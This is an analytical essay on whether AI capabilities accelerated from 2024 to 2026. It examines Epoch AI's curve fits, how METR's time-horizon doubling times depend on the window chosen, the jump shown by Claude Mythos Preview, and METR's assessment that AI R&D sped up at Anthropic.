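Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) instead fitted curves to earlier data and tested which one best predicted later data. Bending a curve to follow random scatter in the earlier data doesn't improve its predictions, because the scatter in the later data will be different.

They used four metrics. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon. The third was an index of mathematical ability, which they built from individual questions on several math benchmarks with the same kind of logistic model. The last was an index from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code. For each metric, the analysts fitted eight curves:

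| Curve | Equation or rule |
|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | One straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Optional bend | A straight line or a line with one breakpoint, whichever has the lower BIC |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) |

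The last five can all accelerate smoothly, with no breakpoint. The hyperbola, like the one AI Impacts fitted to warships, reaches infinity at a finite date. The analysts had already taken the logarithm of METR's horizons, so an exponential in that series means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

They also prepared the data in four ways. One version included only models that set a record when they came out, and another included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two tracked the best available score day by day, either holding it flat between records or drawing a straight line from one record to the next. Daily data reduce the influence of bursts of small releases, which can otherwise look like faster progress.

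For the prediction test, the analysts fitted every curve to a short stretch of early data and measured how badly each one predicted later results. They then added one more observation and repeated the process. They had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly on their predictions for the following six months. They also dropped observations to see whether the best curve changed, and kept any curve that beat the overall best in at least 5 percent of these trials. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

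Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023, however Epoch AI prepared the data. Across those three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level, and their trend was two to three times as steep. This fit implies both a jump in level and a faster rate of improvement in 2024. But several smooth curves also predicted each individual metric well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The evidence that progress accelerated is much stronger than the evidence that the change was sudden rather than gradual.

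The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight, because the analysts chose it after seeing that progress had changed around the time reasoning models appeared. Testing on later data doesn't remove this advantage. The "reasoning" label also covers several developments that arrived within a few months of each other. Developers spent more computing power on each answer and used more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, while models began to write out their reasoning. The split can't show which of these developments was responsible for the change in progress.

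WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such limits. The test could also have missed a real change, because there is only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to estimate the earlier slope precisely. WeirdML is therefore weak evidence against a general acceleration, though it is the only one of the four metrics not built mainly around popular targets for developers.

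A more serious limitation of the three positive results is that they mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Automatic checking makes these subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have deliberately tried to improve their models' performance in them. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found time horizons doubling every two to six months in science questions, math contests and software, so rapid growth is not limited to METR's own tasks. But answers to exam questions in science and math are also easy to check.

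The three results are also not independent. The ECI and the math index both include FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME math contest. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that the agreement between the ECI and METR's horizons may also come from a shared flaw in measurement.

### How METR's doubling time depends on the window

METR's best-known finding is that time horizons double about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks in January, gives very different figures for different periods:

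| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

If the doubling time had been constant, every window would give about the same estimate. The estimates instead fall steadily with both sets of tasks, which suggests that growth accelerated. The choice of window also greatly affects forecasts. In the new series, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has a horizon of about five hours. A year of growth would raise that to 19 hours at the rate since 2019, or to 93 hours at the rate since 2024.

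The shortest window is the most relevant to recent progress but contains the fewest models. METR reestimated only 14 models with the new tasks, and 11 of those models had set records. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but no interval for the doubling time since 2024. The 196-day figure for the new tasks relies on old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because METR did not retest those models.

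Some of the measured speed comes from the new tasks. METR increased the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. These revisions make the trend line steeper, even though the models had not changed. METR thinks the new suite is better overall but that the two suites measure slightly different trends. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

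On March 3, 2026, METR removed a penalty on steep success curves that it had mistakenly included in its fitting procedure. The penalty had made every curve slightly too flat, which tended to lower the 50 percent horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Removing it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, as METR reported later that month, and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

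A 20 percent cut barely affects the trend. When horizons double every 89 days, 20 percent is about 29 days of progress. Cutting the last point of a two-year series by that much would lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to roughly 92. Poleg's *Data Dashboard* gives METR's fitted doubling times with data up to April 2026 as about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, both close to the January figures.

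The horizon of any one recent model is much less certain. METR estimates 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in March 2026. Excluding publicly available tasks reduces this to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did unusually well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

In another check, a METR analyst altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record is strictly better than the real one. The real record includes a few failures on very easy tasks, which flatten the fitted logistic curve and move its 50 percent point toward longer tasks. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50 percent horizon but nearly doubles the 80 percent horizon.

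This may explain a pattern that a commenter noticed on *METR Time Horizons*, a post arguing that horizons were now growing tenfold a year. The 80 percent horizons seemed to have grown quickly until o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, and then returned to their earlier, slower rate, while 50 percent horizons kept growing quickly. METR found that most reasonable changes to its method lower the 50 percent horizons of recent models, and that many raise the 80 percent ones, so at least part of the gap may come from the fitted curve. Correcting errors in the estimated length of tasks might lower the leading 50 percent horizons by a further 30 percent or so, though METR can't rule out anything from zero to 60 percent.

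All this makes it hard to tell what shape the curve has had since 2023. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an analyst refitted METR's results with a model that lets tasks of the same human length differ in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length turned out to be as hard for AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long. The analyst then tried four trends in ability: a straight line, two accelerating curves and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A METR researcher objected that including AI models going back to 2019 would separate the trends. When the analyst added those models, the four trends still performed about equally, but the data showed a kink that none of them followed well. Most of the evidence for a change of rate comes from that kink, and much less comes from progress since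 then.

### The S-curve alternative

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published in February, drew the opposite conclusion from METR's data. They argued that growth in the time horizon might already be past its fastest point. They fitted an S-curve to 15 record-setting models, the latest of which was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025:

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × date + δ₂)

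Here γ is the ceiling that the horizon approaches, and the other two constants set the curve's timing and steepness. An S-curve looks exponential at first, rises fastest at its inflection point and then levels off. The fitted inflection point was June 6, 2025.

This S-curve has a root-mean-square error of about 5 minutes on the observed horizons, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential. But the comparison is biased toward the S-curve. Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimize errors in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. An error of 10 percent is a fraction of a second for GPT-2 and more than 15 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so a fit in minutes depends almost entirely on the latest models. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and the researchers tested it only on the data they had used to fit it. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and say they aimed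 to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast.

They also proposed a richer model in which a language model's basic ability and its reasoning follow separate S-curves:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

For models without reasoning, the reasoning term is zero. Because the two abilities multiply, total growth can keep looking exponential if reasoning starts growing quickly just as basic ability levels off. Ge and colleagues prove more generally that, with any number of staggered S-curves, growth continues until the last curve passes its inflection point and then stops unless there is another breakthrough. In their fit, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own on June 6, 2026.

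This explanation agrees with Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models follow their own trend, and it suggests that the faster rate in 2024 could be temporary, but the forecasts did badly. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. METR's original estimates were 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so the fitted curve must have been at roughly 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June, with a ceiling of about 200 minutes.

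Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the fit, and METR estimates its time horizon at 320 minutes. This was not decisive alone, because the interval of 170 to 729 minutes extends below the simple S-curve's ceiling. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours, more than three times the ceiling, and even the lower estimate of 7 hours 11 minutes is twice the ceiling. No plausible correction to METR's method would make the simple S-curve consistent with these results.

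The two-part model's forecasts were better but still too low. They are about the same as those from METR's seven-month doubling until July 3, 2026, and level off afterwards. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes gives a little over six hours by that date, but Opus 4.6 had already reached about twice that in March. METR's seven-month doubling was therefore too low as well, as one would expect if the rate had risen in 2024.

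The model's most distinctive prediction, that growth would level off after mid-2026, is harder to check with time horizons. METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as less reliable. Globaia reports that the leading horizon was roughly 17 hours by April 2026. If measured horizons stopped rising, it would be hard to tell whether progress had slowed or the suite had run out of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results, also omits some releases. Other kinds of evidence count against a plateau, including METR's assessment of faster progress inside Anthropic, which concerns a separate breakpoint in October 2025.

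*METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses so much computing power that developers can no longer expand it quickly. Two years of doubling every three and a half months would leave horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied. A slowdown would not undo that gain, so someone looking at the whole record years later would see the period after 2024 as a jump in level that took two years.

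## Claude Mythos Preview: a jump, a faster rate or the old trend

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and restricted access to it because of its skill at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The model also scored well above the trend on Anthropic's own index of AI ability. Analysts variously described the result as over eight months of progress in two months, the possible start of a much faster trend, and roughly what one should have expected. Each description has some merit, because they compare the model with different baselines.

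### Three places to bend the line

Anthropic's index, the AECI, uses the same method as the public ECI but adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models and benchmarks link the two sets, so the scores aren't comparable with public ones. In the system card for Mythos Preview, the report of test results that accompanies a model, Anthropic fitted a line with one bend to the Claude models that had set a company record. It tried the bend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the card, lists the slopes in points a year:

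| Bend placed at | Release date | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratio depends so heavily on the breakpoint because an earlier breakpoint spreads the same surplus over more time. Suppose a model scores 6 points above a line that rises by 15 points a year. If the breakpoint came two months before the model, the slope must rise to 51 points a year to reach the new score, which makes the ratio 3.4. If it came six months before, the slope only has to rise to 27 points a year, and the ratio is 1.8. The real ratios don't fall steadily as the breakpoint moves back, because the later segment also has to pass near the scores of the models in between.

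With the bend at Opus 4.6, no models fall between it and Claude Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview's score alone determines the later slope. That slope, 67.4, is a single jump in score divided by two months. If Anthropic had announced the same model with the same score one month later, the slope would have been about 45 and the ratio about 2.9.

The score is also uncertain. Most of the benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview to measure its ability precisely, so its error bars are wide. Anthropic reports that the ratio stayed relatively stable when it removed groups of benchmarks and models, but that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the bend better than its size. Anthropic says it does not know whether the steeper trend will continue.

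### Eight months, six or five

The most dramatic figure comes from *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an independent analysis of the system card. Its calculation is short:

2 months × 4.28 = 8.6 months of progress at the old rate

This calculation uses the largest of the three ratios and assumes that the steeper slope applied throughout the two months between the announcements. It also assumes that the capabilities arrived on the announcement dates. The author points out that Anthropic could easily have announced Mythos Preview earlier or later, since it was not preparing the model for general release.

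The author also read the scores off Anthropic's graph, at about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. At the old rate, that eight-point gain is only six months of progress rather than eight, and the author wondered whether the reading was off. The fitted line is another likely source of the mismatch. Its slope of 67.4 points a year gives a rise of 11 points in two months, not 8, so the line probably started about 3 points below Opus 4.6's actual score. If so, the eight-month figure counts some of Opus 4.6's existing lead as later progress.

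Anthropic soon revised the scores. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, the company had accidentally set the scale using the second of two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and corrected this in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, released on April 16. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists the corrected score for Mythos Preview as 159.2. In the new card, Anthropic estimated that the trend through Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year and that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. By AI Impacts' measure, Mythos Preview was therefore 5.8/13.6 of a year, or about five months, ahead of the trend.

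In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes the corrected jump as about six months of progress in two. This agrees with a five-month lead, because Opus 4.6 was already roughly a month ahead of the trend line and six months of progress in two adds four more. The six-month figure better describes the change between the two models, and it is still a lot of progress for two months.

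*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also converts the jump into a time horizon. The author assumes that horizons had been doubling every three months and that the doubling time shrank in proportion to the index's speedup. This raises the 50 percent horizon from 12 hours to 87. METR later estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of the model, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, in a result quoted below the analysis. The final version may have been better, but 87 hours looks too high. The 80 percent horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, about half what Todd had predicted from the AECI but still well above Opus 4.6's 1 hour 10 minutes.

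### Anthropic's trend and the industry's

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI progress, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos Preview was not far off trend on the ECI, which covers more kinds of ability than METR's software tasks. He adds that a time horizon measured at 50 percent success is a poor guide to reliability, and that recent gains may depend on tools such as code interpreters and on working in subjects where a computer can check the answers. A model could therefore be far ahead of trend at programming without being far ahead in general.

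Todd's claim about the ECI relies on a graph by Ramez Naam, who had converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale. Epoch AI had not published a score for Mythos Preview, so the graph is not a measurement independent of Anthropic's. The conversion gave the model a score of about 161, which Todd heard was probably slightly too high.

Even at 161, the model was close to the industry's trend. Epoch AI found that the best public score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. On April 7 the trend line was at 159.5, which puts Mythos Preview about five weeks ahead, well inside the range Epoch AI would expect for a new record. Sixteen days later, on April 23, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7, so the industry's best score would have been about the same by then without Mythos Preview.

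Epoch AI's line is fitted to data that include the April and June records, so it is not an entirely neutral baseline for judging them. A line fitted only to the eleven reasoning-model records up to March rises by 13.4 points a year, and the next two records were 2.3 and 1.4 points above it. Each score is uncertain by around 3 points, so this is at most a slight upward drift.

Anthropic's jump is compatible with the industry's steady progress because Anthropic had been behind. On the public index, Opus 4.5 was 4.3 points below the industry's line when it came out, and Opus 4.6 was 2.2 points below. If the converted score is right, Anthropic then gained 6 points in two months and went from about two months behind the trend to one month ahead. Marcus is right that this was no great departure for the field, but the jump in Anthropic's own series was still unusual, because its competitors' record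 normally rises by 2 or 3 points in that time.

The indexes may also measure different things. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's has more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps with tools, while the top of the public index depends more on mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's more closely for signs that AI is speeding up AI research. That is reasonable, but outsiders can't check most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index.

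### The jump in cyber skills

Cybersecurity gives the best evidence of a jump larger than the industry's ordinary progress. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that the latest cyber results exceeded both trends it had estimated earlier, but considered it too early to say that a new trend had begun. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack on Cooling Tower, one of AISI's simulated networks, and did so in three of ten attempts.

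Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including AISI's, into a separate index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had been roughly as good as GPT-5.5, which explains some of the disagreement about whether the released version was special.

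These benchmarks mostly test whether a model can exploit a known weakness. The most striking evidence about finding new weaknesses is a count of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organizations, which was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and organizations that search much harder will find more with any competent tool. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited software library. The count broke from its past level, but it can't show how much of the increase came from a better model.

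### Explanations and their predictions

Todd considers four explanations for the score. First, it might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have caught up after lagging. Second, Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power in training, which would bring forward gains that otherwise would have come later. Third, the model might have learned general skills for long tasks, in which case progress on those tasks should keep accelerating. Fourth, AI might already be making Anthropic's researchers productive enough to sustain a much faster pace. Todd finds the first two most plausible.

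Several clues suggest that Mythos Preview's gain came from a larger model. It cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which Todd takes as a sign that it was about five times larger. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, also attributes the gain to size and adds that Anthropic probably took longer to evaluate Mythos Preview than earlier models.

Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people responsible for them, who said that the AI models of the time had given them no significant help. The company calls these accounts its most direct evidence but also the hardest to share, because the details are sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information, but most readers cannot check the claim themselves.

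A better public argument against the fourth explanation is that help from AI could hardly explain a tripling. Any such help must have come mainly from models older than Mythos Preview. Todd reports that Anthropic's staff estimated that Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity, at the median, and people tend to overestimate such gains. Research also needs computing power to test ideas, so even a true doubling of researchers' output would speed up progress by much less than a factor of two.

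The explanations lead to different predictions about later models. On the public index, a straight line through Anthropic's six records from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.7 points a year. The forecasts for a one-off jump and for a lasting doubled rate both start from Mythos Preview's 161, and the forecast for a chance outlier follows the old line:

| Expected best public Claude score | June 9, 2026 | August 13, 2026 |
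|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | 163 | 166 |
| Lasting doubled rate | 166 | 171 |
| Chance outlier | 158 | 160 |
| Actual best score | 162.5 | 162.5 |

The actual score is from Claude Fable 5, which came out on June 9, the same day as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The score's interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so in June it fitted a one-off jump best but did not quite rule out a doubled rate. By mid-August no publicly scored Claude model had beaten it, and the doubled-rate prediction was more than 8 points too high, while the one-off-jump prediction was slightly too high.

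Comparing each later model with Anthropic's old line gives a more specific picture:

| Model | Release date | Public ECI | Distance from Anthropic's old line | Distance from industry trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | April 16 | 155.9 | +0.3 | −3.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | May 28 | 157.7 | +0.5 | −3.8 |
| Fable 5 | June 9 | 162.5 | +4.8 | +0.5 |
| Opus 5 | July 24 | 161.6 | +2.2 | −2.1 |

The next two Opus models fell almost exactly on the old trend line. Anthropic (2026) also concluded that Opus 4.8 did not go beyond Mythos Preview. Fable 5, however, was nearly as far above the line as Mythos Preview had been, so Mythos Preview's score was probably not just a measurement error. The pattern looks like a new class of model that started about 5 points higher, while the older class improved at its usual pace. Opus 5 then closed some of the gap, though its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) says it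 was not more capable overall than Fable 5.

This is the best reading of the data up to August, but it relies heavily on Fable 5's score. If Anthropic built Fable 5 from the same base as Mythos Preview, the two models' scores are not fully independent, and a single lucky training run could explain both.

The industry's record score is harder to interpret. No model beat Fable 5 between June 9 and mid-August, and by then the best score was 2 points below Epoch AI's extrapolated line. But Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*, a page that ranks the model against others, gave the best score as 173 in mid-November. The line was then at 168, with a 90 percent range up to almost 174. If the rate had doubled in April, the record would have reached about 177, so 173 is roughly halfway between the old trend and a doubled one.

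About a point of that gain may come from refitting the index, because the score for Opus 4.7 had also risen since September, from 155.9 to 157. The comparison also assumes that the new leader came out in November. If it came out earlier, it was further above the line on its release date. A lasting fourfold speedup would have put the record above 190 by then, so the public scores rule out such a speedup for the industry. They are not yet enough to distinguish the old rate from a moderately faster one.

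More records could do that, but they would not settle every question about Mythos Preview. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model can get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field, so a large jump in cyber skills might hardly move the index. The public series also leaves out models that a company uses only internally, which could be improving faster than the models it releases.

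## The 2026 assessment of faster progress inside Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic let outside evaluators examine some of its unreleased models' scores and much of its internal data. METR published the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on November 5. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup. Outsiders can check some of the evidence for the faster rate but very little of the evidence about its cause.

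### Access and redactions

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on the findings, reports that their combined effort equaled about two and a half people working full time. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing data.

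The evaluators held about 15 interviews with key staff on agreed topics, which excluded the most sensitive ones. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces a summary of the data they received. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) The data include benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in many areas, headcount, gains in algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and counts of code. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

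This is far more than outsiders usually get, but most of it came through Anthropic. Two of the company's researchers met often with METR, collected data for it and did some of the analysis. METR believes these two knew more about measuring the acceleration than anyone else at Anthropic. It could hardly have done the work without them, but an evaluator who relies on the company's staff in this way will notice bad reasoning more easily than missing data.

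METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the public version. METR kept the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. The findings did depend on it, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make the work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster too.

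thezvi infers that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. Evidence can be informative without all pointing in the same direction.

### The ratio of two slopes

The published estimate is again a ratio of slopes on the AECI, before and after October 2025. METR puts it at 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the earlier rate was 13.6 points a year, as Anthropic had estimated, the new rate is about 26, with an interval from 20 to 38. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani describe this speedup as Anthropic making as much benchmark progress in the past year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

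The October 2025 breakpoint is almost the same as the one at Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave Anthropic a ratio of 2.0 in April, before it corrected its scores. METR had a full year of data after the bend instead of six months. But if the evaluators chose the date by looking at the scores, their interval will be too narrow unless it allows for that choice.

A year of data also doesn't remove the influence of one large jump. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above Anthropic's old trend. If the company had made that jump and otherwise continued at 13.6 points a year, it would have gained 19.4 points in twelve months, or 1.4 times the usual amount. So that jump could account for nearly half of the extra growth, and the rest has to come from later models.

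Six figures for the speedup were in circulation by early November, and they are easy to confuse:

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
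| METR's overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

The range from 1.1 to 2.9, which comes from Bot Mutiny's account of the report, shows how the estimate changes when analysts make other choices about the method. The 95 percent interval instead covers random variation in the data, assuming the method is right. An estimate of 1.1 means almost no acceleration, so someone who prefers the choices that produce it could reasonably say that little has changed. All the alternative estimates are above 1, which is some evidence that progress has accelerated, but they use much the same data and would share any flaw in it.

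METR's overall judgment is the opinion of its project staff, not a statistical result. Most of them thought progress was about twice as fast, though they disagreed among themselves and wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The judgment covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. According to Chan and Huamani, METR acknowledges that progress may not have sped up in the same way on messier work. Epoch AI found the same weakness in its evidence for the 2024 acceleration.

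METR's summary, translated into German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, also gives reasons why the estimate might be too low. One is that the AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Another is that some growth rates seem to have increased again recently, which an average over the year would understate.

### Three models that nobody outside can test

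The 1.9 figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card because METR added data from new, unreleased Anthropic models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. It had already disclosed Model 2 in an August risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had no plans to release that model.

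These models matter more than the small change from 1.7 to 1.9 suggests. The internal scores don't fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate, because the newest models score too far above that trend. As thezvi concedes, someone who looked only at public models could argue for such a jump, and the public scores up to August fitted it well. The case for a change of rate therefore depends heavily on three models whose scores outsiders can't reproduce.

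Unreleased models also need to be dated consistently with released ones. Suppose an analyst dates released models by their release and unreleased ones by the end of training. If release usually comes two months after training ends, a gain that seems to have taken twelve months from a released model to an unreleased one would have taken fourteen with consistent dates, and a ratio of 1.9 would fall to 1.6. Using the end of training for every model would avoid the problem, and someone with internal access could do that more easily than an outsider.

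### Anthropic against the rest of the field

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent speedup comes from an error in the baseline. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In that case, the competitors' scores are a worse guide to ability, and the figure for Anthropic alone is more accurate.

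Some of the difference could also come from Anthropic catching up, since Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.3 points below the industry's trend on the public index in November 2025. Closing that gap in a year would raise Anthropic's growth from 14 points to about 18, or 1.3 times the old rate. If the points on the two indexes are similar in size, that increase is roughly a third of the extra growth METR measured. Infobae lists a related caveat from METR, that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

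A third of the acceleration is a lot for catch-up to explain, but most of the acceleration remains unexplained. Anthropic would have had to move well ahead of its competitors' public models to gain the remaining 8 points or so, and its internal models may have done so. However, competitors also have internal models, and METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, so comparing Anthropic's unreleased models with everyone else's released ones would probably overstate its lead.

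### Training compute and money

Anthropic uses more computing power to train its models every year, but this alone can't explain why progress sped up. If the index rises steadily when computing power grows at a steady rate, a steeper rise would require faster growth in computing power. METR had the company's figures for training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. The public can't check this, but it is probably the most reliable part of METR's case about causes, because checking whether a known quantity grew faster is much simpler than working out how much AI helped with research.

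The finding weakens the explanation that Mythos Preview's unusually large training run produced gains that would otherwise have come later. A large run could still explain that one model, but it doesn't explain the whole year well if training compute stayed close to its earlier growth trend.

Money could still explain the faster progress inside Anthropic even if training compute doesn't. Todd puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. A company growing that fast can spend more on researchers, data and computing power for experiments, all of which could speed up progress.

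Money can also buy more AI labor, which makes the effects of AI and spending harder to separate. Suppose Anthropic doubles its budget for running AI agents and its research speeds up. The agents would not have run without the money, and the money would have achieved much less if the agents had not been capable. Both caused the speedup, so it can't be cleanly divided into a percentage for each.

This makes METR's best-known figure about causes hard to interpret. According to Bot Mutiny, METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration and calls this judgment substantially uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80 percent of the increase would be 0.72 of the old rate. AI alone would then have raised the speed to about 1.7 times the old rate, and everything else would have added less than 0.2. But the other 20 percent doesn't necessarily measure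 what spending contributed, since spending also pays for the AI.

The guess also applies to the acceleration in October 2026, not to the whole year since the breakpoint. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. The timing suggests the same, because AI could have caused a break in October 2025 only if its contribution had risen sharply by then, before Anthropic had any of the models that its staff later credited with large productivity gains.

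The public index for the industry also began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, when AI models could have helped their developers only a little. A near-doubling can evidently happen for other reasons, so the size of the 2025 break is weak evidence that AI caused it.

The rate of progress after the break is more informative. A one-off cause, such as a better training method, should change the rate once. If AI is the cause, progress should keep getting faster as the models improve. The rise in the estimates from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9 looks like this pattern, but the three figures cover mostly the same models, and part of the rise came from adding internal models. Seeing the pattern clearly would take another year of scores, and preferably two.

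According to uncutnews.ch's translation, METR's evaluators initially thought a marked acceleration would be surprising. Research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing computing power, so some other input would have had to grow remarkably. Their initial doubt makes their conclusion somewhat more persuasive than if they had been looking for confirmation, but the conclusion doesn't identify which input grew.

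### Twelve times as productive?

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR considers these answers very weak evidence. As Infobae explains, people put little effort into them, and a gain for an individual isn't an equal gain for the company. The question is hard even for a careful respondent. A researcher who uses AI to run forty small analyses in a week can truthfully say the work would have taken months by hand. But without AI, she would have run only the three most promising analyses and learned most of what she needed.

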